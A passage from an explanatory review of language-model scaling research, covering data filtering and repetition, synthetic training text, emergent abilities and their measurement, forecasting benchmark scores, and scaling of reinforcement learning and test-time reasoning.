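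For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered web text overtook text filtered by RefinedWeb, a fairly strict filter, after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extended the trend to 240 trillion tokens and estimated that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text near 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute they give for the largest pretraining runs so far, and the estimate extrapolates over a 24,000-fold increase in text. Their result is a good reason to loosen filters as compute budgets grow, but not to abandon them now.

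In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* as well, the best choice is probably a moderate filter with some repetition. In its experiments, training on all the unfiltered text beat repeating strictly filtered text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports the opposite for German, where models that repeated a strictly filtered collection well past four passes stayed ahead of one trained on new, unfiltered text throughout. The German study measured test scores, and Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work in which a quality filter raised test scores without lowering the loss on good text. The German study's models were also small, with about a billion parameters in the extra run at larger scale.

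*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) examines how small trials can mislead a developer who is choosing a filter or a mixture of sources. Suppose a collection of 10 billion excellent tokens makes up a tenth of the training text. A trial on 100 billion tokens goes through the collection once, but the final run on 10 trillion tokens goes through it a hundred times.

### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or over 36 trillion a year. It is less clear how much a new model can learn from that text.

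Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters at Meta. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages, either in clearer English or as questions and answers, and write new textbook chapters from outlines. Models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on the originals, and models trained only on textbooks did clearly worse. But models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the training set was large. The original pages were unfiltered, so part of this gain may come from cleanup that a good filter would also do.

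The benefit shrank for larger models in these experiments, but grew with model size in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026). The results probably differ because real text was scarcer in the later study. Kang and colleagues compared model sizes on 50 billion tokens, about 17 per parameter for their largest model. The later study gave a model of 1.5 billion parameters only 200 million real tokens, so it had capacity to spare for rewritten versions. Both studies found that beyond some point, more capable generators did not produce better training text.

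A generator trained on trillions of tokens can pass on knowledge that the small collection lacks, so such experiments may overstate what generation alone can add. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using a generator trained on only the same 200 million tokens. Training a new model of equal size on the generator's output and the original text still lowered the loss from 3.57 nats to about 3.43. They attribute the gain to the new model learning its own patterns from the text as well as the generator's, much like a small ensemble.

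Training on model output can also make a model worse. If one document in a million mentions some rare fact, a sample of 100,000 generated documents will probably leave it out, and a model trained only on that sample cannot learn it. Over several rounds of such training, the generated text becomes more uniform and less realistic, which researchers call model collapse. The danger is greatest when generated text replaces human text, and mixing the two reduces it. Kang and colleagues tested a single round and saw no deterioration with rewritten pages, but mixtures with generated textbooks showed patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. Generated text is safer in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers and discard the wrong ones.

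*BeyondWeb*, a 2025 study from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, recommends rewriting good sources in varied styles. But it also concludes that there is "no silver bullet" and that generating useful text gets harder as models get larger and training gets longer.

Developers disclose little about how they use synthetic text. Kang and colleagues cite Microsoft's account of Phi-4, a small model trained partly on generated text in the style of textbooks. Microsoft says this text improved the model's reasoning but can increase factual errors. Kang and colleagues also cite Meta's use of generated reasoning examples in a separate stage after the main pretraining. Patel and Han take it as obvious that the leading laboratories use synthetic text widely, but leave open whether it can replace new human text. OpenAI and Google have not published the size of the training sets for GPT-4 and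 Gemini Ultra, or how much of the text in them was generated by models.

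## Does a lower loss bring new abilities, and can they be predicted?

Developers filter, repeat and generate training text to lower the loss further, because a model with a lower loss can usually do more. But the scaling laws predict only the loss. If an ability appears suddenly at some scale, developers cannot predict it from smaller models, so they learn what the large model can do only after paying to train it.

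### Scores that leave chance level

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As training compute increases, scores on a task that tests such an ability stay at chance level and then rise. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) compared published results from five model families: GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM and Google's conversational LaMDA. In one test, models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train. LaMDA models stayed near zero until 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 FLOP. LaMDA therefore needed roughly five times as much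 training compute as GPT-3 to gain the same ability.

In another test, Word in Context, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 failed because it reads text in only one direction, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. But PaLM, which also reads in one direction, scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. More scale was enough to beat chance, although the flat results from smaller models had suggested otherwise.

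Some techniques also help only above a certain scale. Prompting models to write out intermediate steps gave better answers than ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse, though another team soon got it to work in smaller models of a different type. Wei and colleagues therefore warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better training text could lower it.

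The plots also have few points. PaLM scored much higher on Word in Context with 540 billion parameters than with 62 billion, but the larger version used almost nine times as much training compute. With no version in between, the plot can't show whether the score rose suddenly or steadily.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If p is the chance of getting each token right, and mistakes are independent, the chance of a fully right answer is p^10:

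| Each token right | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

When the probability a model gives each correct token rises from 80 to 90 to 95 percent, the loss per token roughly halves at each step, from 0.22 to 0.11 to 0.05 nats. If a long answer counts as right only when every token is right, the share of right answers can therefore stay near zero and then rise sharply while the loss follows an ordinary power law.

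A small test makes a new ability seem to appear even more suddenly. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will score zero on about nine in ten 100-question tests.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four publicly accessible GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The share of fully correct answers jumped between model sizes. When they instead counted the mistakes in the same answers, performance improved smoothly. When they tested the models on many more questions, even the smallest did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts, although mistakes in real arithmetic are not independent.

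They then looked at the BIG-bench tasks on which researchers had claimed emergence. More than 92 percent of the claims rested on one of two scores, an exact match with the right answer or full credit for giving the right option the highest probability. Both scores are very common, so the percentage alone is weak evidence. A check on LaMDA gives stronger evidence because it kept the tasks and model outputs the same and changed only the score. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

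Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced a jump in measured ability by changing how they scored small image networks. As the networks grew, their error in reproducing photographs fell steadily, but the number of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that emergence is impossible, and they could not run PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the right answers was falling in small models whose scores were still near chance. They pointed out that this did not tell them at what scale the scores would start to rise.

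*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, objects that a model's usefulness often depends on an all-or-nothing result, and that it is unclear whether one can predict that result from a smooth score. For example, a phone number with nine of its ten digits right still reaches the wrong person. Researchers may also find the right smooth score only in hindsight, after they have seen which task shows a jump.

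### Jumps that remain under a smooth score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted ability against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on English and Chinese text, with the same vocabulary and mixture of sources for every model. They tested the models on 12 tasks, in many cases at several points during training.

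Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they reached it through more parameters or more tokens. This explains why a smaller model can have an ability that seemed to require a large one. LLaMA 13B, for example, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, because it was trained on more and better-filtered text.

On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), models of every size scored at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

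Du and colleagues checked the two exams with smooth scores. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed at chance level until the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but it can improve just because a model becomes less confident in its guesses. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on one random option gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25 percent gets 0.75, although it has no more information about the answer. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

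That weakens the LaMDA check somewhat, though the tasks were different. Du and colleagues did not repeat their test with a smooth measure on the mathematics problems, where one wrong step can spoil the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain those two jumps.

If the threshold is known, a scaling law gives the model size at which the ability should appear. For a fixed amount of text, Du and colleagues use a law of the form L = E + (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ is a constant and E is the floor. The loss reaches a threshold η when

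N = N₀ / (η − E)^(1/α)

With an exponent of 0.35, reaching a threshold 10 percent closer to E takes about 35 percent more parameters. But a developer can't know where the threshold is until they have seen some model cross it. The value of 2.2 also applies only to this text and vocabulary.

Chance in training can produce jumps too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares networks that differ only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting parameters. The networks learned addition and were then tested on numbers of a different length. The paper scores each network by its largest loss on any token of the right answer, a measure that cannot jump if the loss on every token changes smoothly. The networks still fell into separate clusters of good and bad results, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the only cause of jumps.

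*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports related results for Pythia models, using ten random seeds for each size. In a task that required repeating a pattern, all ten models learned to give the right next token at 160 million parameters and at 410 million, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned such tasks earlier on average, though the timing varied randomly. The study counts a task as learned when the right token becomes the most probable one. Because this rule is all-or-nothing, the results are better evidence that learning is random than that it is sudden.

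Most developers train only one model of each large size, so a jump in ability between two sizes may partly reflect a lucky random seed. A forecast could then give only the probability that a model of a certain size will have the ability.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on what happens inside models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. They don't yet know which jumps in behaviour come from a real change in the internal mechanism.

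### Forecasting a large model's scores

OpenAI put its methods to a fair test with GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the company registered predictions on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, before training had finished. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm makes small successes count. A rise from 1 to 2 percent on a problem improves the measure as much as a rise from 40 to 80 percent.

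OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the predictions for most of the other groups were nearly as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. In the text, OpenAI did not say how large the errors were.

OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. The forecast was therefore about how much better GPT-4 would be at problems that small models could already solve occasionally. It also does not give the overall score directly. Two problems with pass rates of 50 percent each have the same average logarithm as two with pass rates of 25 and 100 percent, but the average pass rate is 50 percent for the first pair and 62.5 percent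 for the second.

Meta used two steps for the largest Llama 3 model, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains:

1. Using small runs of up to 10^22 FLOP, Meta fitted a line that relates compute to the loss on the right answers in a test.
2. It then fitted an S-shaped curve that relates this loss to the share of questions answered correctly. For this step, it added the older Llama 2 models, some of which had used more compute than the small runs.

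An S-shaped curve suits a test score because the score cannot fall much below chance or rise above 100 percent. The large model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest small run. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Meta says the forecast only slightly underestimated the final score, but gives no figure for the error.

The extrapolation in compute is impressive, but the second step was less demanding because results from the Llama 2 models already covered the upper part of the curve. The prediction also covers only one test, on which earlier models had done well. According to OpenAI, GPT-3.5 had scored 85.2 percent on it.

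The second step can fail for multiple-choice questions. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probability that models assign to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.20, which lowers the loss on it from 2.30 to 1.61 nats. If the probability of one wrong answer also rises, from 0.05 to 0.25, the model now gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

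### Using other developers' models

A researcher who cannot afford a series of training runs can use models that others have released. But two model families trained with the same compute may have very different abilities, because one developer had better training text or methods.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted scaling laws to about 100 public models. They assume that a few underlying measures of capability account for a model's scores on many tests, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. If one family needs three times the compute of another to reach the same capabilities, both families' scores on a new task should still follow the same curve as their capabilities increase.

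With this method, Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities others had called emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from smaller models. They also report using simpler tests to predict precisely how well models such as GPT-4 would act as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

These laws require a model's results on related tests, so they are better at predicting one score from others than at predicting the scores of a model that does not yet exist. Training models on test-like tasks can also distort these laws. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that this practice makes scores look more predictable, while making it harder to separate the effect of scale from the effect of a model's release date. Newer models are often both larger and better prepared for well-known tests.

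### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, the score falls as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected examples. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model reads how a bet turned out and then judges whether it was worth taking given the odds. The outcome is a distraction, because a sensible bet can still lose.

OpenAI's older models did worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, making the curve U-shaped. A plausible reason is that a medium-sized model is good enough to pick up the misleading pattern in the examples, but only a larger one can work out the odds. GPT-4 was also trained differently from the older models, so scale may not be the only reason it did better.

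Extending the downward trend would have given the wrong direction of change as well as the wrong amount. OpenAI cites the task as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict. It notes that even on HumanEval, larger models sometimes do worse on individual problems.

### How many tasks follow a simple curve?

Published forecasts may give too good an impression, since a team is more likely to show a task that worked. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, therefore went through all 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, the study that had accurately forecast an average over 17 tests. Lourie and colleagues asked whether each task on its own followed the usual formula:

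score = a × e^(cL) + b

Here L is the loss on a chosen set of test text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, closely followed this simple formula. On the others, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly along an S-shaped curve. A different formula might predict some of the tasks with S-shaped curves, so the share of predictable tasks could be higher than 39 percent.

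The results also depended on which text Lourie and colleagues used to measure the loss. On HellaSwag, models trained on the web collections C4 and RedPajama followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better than those trained on RedPajama at the same loss. On CoQA, which tests conversational question answering, switching from C4 to code reversed which training collection looked better.

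They also compared ten tasks that two projects had both used. The trend on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which had used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project, probably because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. They left out one test because a version of the scoring software contained wrong answers.

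As Lourie and colleagues acknowledge, most of these are measurement problems that better methods could fix. The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and a task may show no trend because none of them could do it yet. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites more encouraging work from 2025, in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in compute when researchers kept the training conditions the same.

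Because the curves vary, Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict them instead of fitting a fixed formula. The network learned from the records of public models, and it predicts how a model's accuracy will continue from the accuracy so far and the losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped scaling laws. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data. However, it continues a curve that has already begun, which is easier than forecasting a model's accuracy before training starts. A low average error can also hide large misses on the few tasks where accuracy jumps, because tasks where it barely changes are easy to predict.

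### Averages, single tasks and new abilities

The same collection of models produced an accurate forecast of an average score but irregular curves for most single tasks. This can happen because errors partly cancel in an average. If a forecaster misses each of 17 tasks by about 10 points in random directions, the average will be off by only about 2.4 points. Errors in the same direction do not cancel, so an average is still hard to predict if, for example, the large model has better training text than the small ones.

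For a single task, a forecast is most reliable when small models already succeed occasionally, the training method stays the same, and the test has enough questions to detect rare successes. HumanEval met these conditions for GPT-4, at least on the problems that OpenAI kept. When every small model scores at chance, there is very little evidence on which to base a forecast. A falling loss on the right answers suggests that the score may eventually rise, but Wei and colleagues could not use it to predict when, or at what model size, that would happen.

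In 2022, researchers counted dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest PaLM model did no better than chance, and called them prime candidates for future emergence. Those tasks already had tests, but an ability that nobody has thought to test has no score to extrapolate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes releasing a model and watching how people use it as one of the best ways to find such abilities, though this would reveal a dangerous ability too late.

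## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have scaling laws too?

A forecast from smaller models assumes that the training method stays the same, but the method changed in late 2024. That September, OpenAI announced o1, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Other developers soon did the same, mostly with problems whose answers a program can check.

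Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can change what a model can do without changing its parameter count or its number of pretraining tokens. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported results on AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. The older GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems. The same trained o1 model solved 74 percent with one attempt at each problem, 83 percent when it gave the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

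The change may also barely show in total training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero, only 3.75 percent of the compute it used for pretraining.

### Learning from marked attempts

In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a model writes 16 attempts at each mathematics problem. A program scores each attempt +1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Training makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average score is −0.5, so each right attempt is 1.5 above average and each wrong one is 0.5 below.

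If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally. It also yields little information for the compute it uses, because an attempt of several thousand tokens receives a single score, while pretraining has a right answer for every token.

### More reasoning instead of a larger model

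OpenAI published two curves for o1's accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and one against the compute used for reasoning when the model answers. Both are roughly straight lines when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. The lines must flatten before accuracy reaches 100 percent. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so the curves don't show how much compute a given accuracy required.

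In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether extra reasoning can replace a larger model, using a version of PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems. They fine-tuned the model to revise its own answers and trained a verifier to score each step of a solution. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. Revising one answer several times suited easier problems, where the first try was often nearly right. Harder problems could need many separate attempts or a search guided by the verifier. Choosing the method by difficulty gave about the same accuracy as picking the best of many attempts, with up to four times less compute.

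They then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered without extra reasoning. The fair amount of extra reasoning depends on how much people use the model. Suppose both models train on X tokens and the larger one generates Y tokens for users. If the larger model has M times the parameters, the smaller one can generate

M + 3(M − 1) × X/Y

times as many tokens for the same total compute. With M = 14, that is about 400 times as many if users need a tenth as many tokens as pretraining did, 53 times if they need the same number, and 18 times if they need ten times as many.

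On easy problems, extra reasoning was a better use of compute than a larger model, even when the model was heavily used. On harder problems, extra reasoning was often better under light use, but the larger model was better under heavy use. On the hardest problems, extra reasoning helped very little, and more pretraining was the better use of compute.

This comparison somewhat favors the small model. The larger one was trained on the same amount of text, whereas the Chinchilla rule would use 14 times the compute to increase both parameters and text. Snell and colleagues also did not count the compute used to estimate each problem's difficulty.

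*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a later study, reports more extreme substitutions, including a model with one billion parameters that beat one with 405 billion on the same kind of problems. A separate verifier helped the small model, and the comparison in the title doesn't count the verifier's parameters. The best method again depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem.

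### An S-curve for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether the results of reinforcement learning are predictable. For one model and one set of training problems, they fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

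Their largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the rest. It predicted a ceiling of 0.645 for the score, which levelled off near 0.65. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 hours and successfully predicted the run up to 45,000. Repeating a smaller run three times suggested an error margin of about 0.02 on the ceiling.

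These predictions are good, but they extrapolate much less far than the ones for pretraining. Each was made from the early part of a run and tested on the later part of the same run, over a two- or threefold increase in compute. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming scores from separate, smaller models, over at least a thousandfold increase.

The ceiling also depends on the training method. Calculating the last layer more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Larger batches and longer reasoning slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a developer who judges methods by short trials can choose the wrong one. Many other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. Using a larger model improved both the ceiling and the speed. The mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

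### Why the ceiling is hard to see early

A power law for the reducible loss has a constant slope on log-log axes. An S-curve starts slowly, steepens and flattens again, so its slope in one part does not reliably predict its slope in the next. Khatri and colleagues also tried fitting a power law that approaches a ceiling. Fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74, while the S-curve gave 0.645 both times.

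Far above C_mid, the S-curve itself becomes a power law, with the gap to the ceiling shrinking as C^(−B). A power law fitted only to late data, from about 30,000 to 60,000 hours, gave the right ceiling, but by then the developer has paid for much of the run.

The S-curve does not remove this difficulty altogether. Far below C_mid, the gain is approximately

(A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B

so a high ceiling with a late midpoint looks the same as a low ceiling with an early one. Here are two made-up curves that both start at 20 percent, with B = 1:

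| Compute | Ceiling 60%, midpoint 100 | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| 10 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 30 | 29.2% | 30.4% |
| 100 | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| 1,000 | 56.4% | 86.7% |
| 10,000 | 59.6% | 98.4% |

With noisy scores, nobody could tell these apart using only the first three rows. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, because most of their runs ended before the score levelled off. They fitted straight lines to the rising part instead, and those lines cannot show where progress will stop.

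### What does the next step cost?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning scales badly and that developers have not yet felt the effects. He compared the slopes of OpenAI's two o1 curves. Increasing reasoning at the time of use 100-fold raised accuracy on AIME from about 20 to 80 percent, while increasing reinforcement learning 100-fold raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. This is consistent with a later OpenAI chart that continued the curve to o3, in which accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 percent as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

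Ord then compares these gains with those from pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. By two published estimates, matching one such step with longer reasoning alone takes about 1,000 times more reasoning, which is three tenfold increases. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases, matching the step takes six, or a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

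Reinforcement learning has been a bargain anyway, in his view, because it started from almost nothing. The arithmetic changes once it costs as much as pretraining:

| Reinforcement learning compute, as a share of pretraining | Total training compute after another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

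Ord read an xAI chart as showing that Grok 4 had reached the third row in July 2025. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that one more tenfold increase would use up the gains available for little extra compute.

That would leave longer reasoning, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model. Ord found that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from reasoning about 30 times longer, and a smaller part came from better answers at the same length. His preprint *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* concludes that most further gains from this approach will require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

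In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts much of this, including that extra reasoning is often a more efficient use of compute than extra reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already do with enough reasoning. But it points out that reinforcement learning also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of reasoning had solved before. It also considers the 10,000-fold figure poorly supported, because the figure relies on slopes estimated from a few points on charts without numbers, and better methods can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, their own method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

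Doubling the slope would halve the number of tenfold increases needed, so the 10,000-fold increase would become a hundredfold one and the millionfold increase a thousandfold one. Even so, a developer already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining would need about 500 times the total training compute for one GPT-sized step. Ord's exact figures are weak, but his point about the small starting base holds even if they are far off.

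However, one kind of compute can't substitute for the other at a fixed rate along a whole S-curve, because another tenfold increase adds many points in the middle of the curve but almost none near the ceiling. If a training method levels off at 65 percent, no amount of extra compute will raise it to 80, but a better method or a larger model might.

### How long does the extra cost last?

Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, thanks to smaller models, shorter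 reasoning, better software and cheaper chips.

At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in cost would disappear in about one and a half to two years. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow, because very small models may never become good general agents. The trend may also look faster than it is, since models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

This answers the worry about a fixed task better than the one about the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress in top scores required more expensive models. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI similarly expects access to the best models for long tasks to get more expensive, while ordinary users get today's abilities from smaller, cheaper models.

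In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research points out that the bill for running a model can rise because the model takes on larger tasks, not only because it needs more reasoning for the same work. If a model writes a program ten times as long using ten times as many tokens, the cost per line has not changed. Redwood Research argues that most recent progress probably did not come from unsustainable increases in reasoning.

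### Dividing compute between the stages

Developers also have to decide how much compute each stage should get. Shen and colleagues studied this with chess, where an experiment costs far less than with ordinary text. They pretrained models of 5 million to a billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on puzzles, giving a reward only if every move was right. Their fitted law for the score after reinforcement learning is

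R = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C_RL/C_ref)

L is the loss after pretraining, C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute. The first term means that a better base model scores higher after the same reinforcement learning. The second means that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds g to the score, and g was larger for models pretrained on more text.

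When the compute budget was small, pretraining was the better use of it, because reinforcement learning did little for a weak model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent for a model with 20 million parameters. Under the fitted law, the best share also rose with model size, from about 20 percent at 50 million parameters to 28 percent at 680 million. The best amount of pretraining text stayed close to the amount given by the Chinchilla rule.

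In a smaller check, they pretrained a billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Versions pretrained for longer again scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster. This supports the form of the law outside chess, but one model size isn't enough to confirm the shares.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives a different answer for large budgets. In this mathematical model of pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, pretraining always gets the most compute, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls as the budget grows. The two results may describe different parts of the same curve. Shen and colleagues' law also has no ceiling, so it could overstate the value of reinforcement learning at budgets beyond their experiments.

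The best split also depends on which measure the developer wants to improve. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning greatly improved the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt, but in the larger models it hardly changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. More pretraining often improved the second measure more. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

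Shen and colleagues count only training compute. Roberts and colleagues, whose laws favour small and heavily overtrained models, include the cost of answering by adding a term for the number of attempts, k:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the loss on a task when any of the k attempts may be right, and G and γ are further fitted constants. A smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute, which shrinks the last term. But this law leaves out reinforcement learning, and it covers short, separate attempts instead of one long chain of reasoning. To choose model size, pretraining text, reinforcement learning and reasoning length together, a developer would have to combine the two laws. The experiments behind those laws used different tasks, and none used a model with more than about a billion parameters.

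## Is larger-scale pretraining still improving the best models?

As developers moved compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, many observers concluded that larger pretraining runs no longer produced worthwhile gains. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

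OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, without giving its size or training compute. Because OpenAI charged about 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's output as for GPT-4o's, the forecasting group AI Futures Project guessed in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that GPT-4.5 was about five times as large. GPT-4.5 seemed to know more and invent facts less often, but the much cheaper GPT-4.1 did better on benchmarks overall. OpenAI soon announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API.

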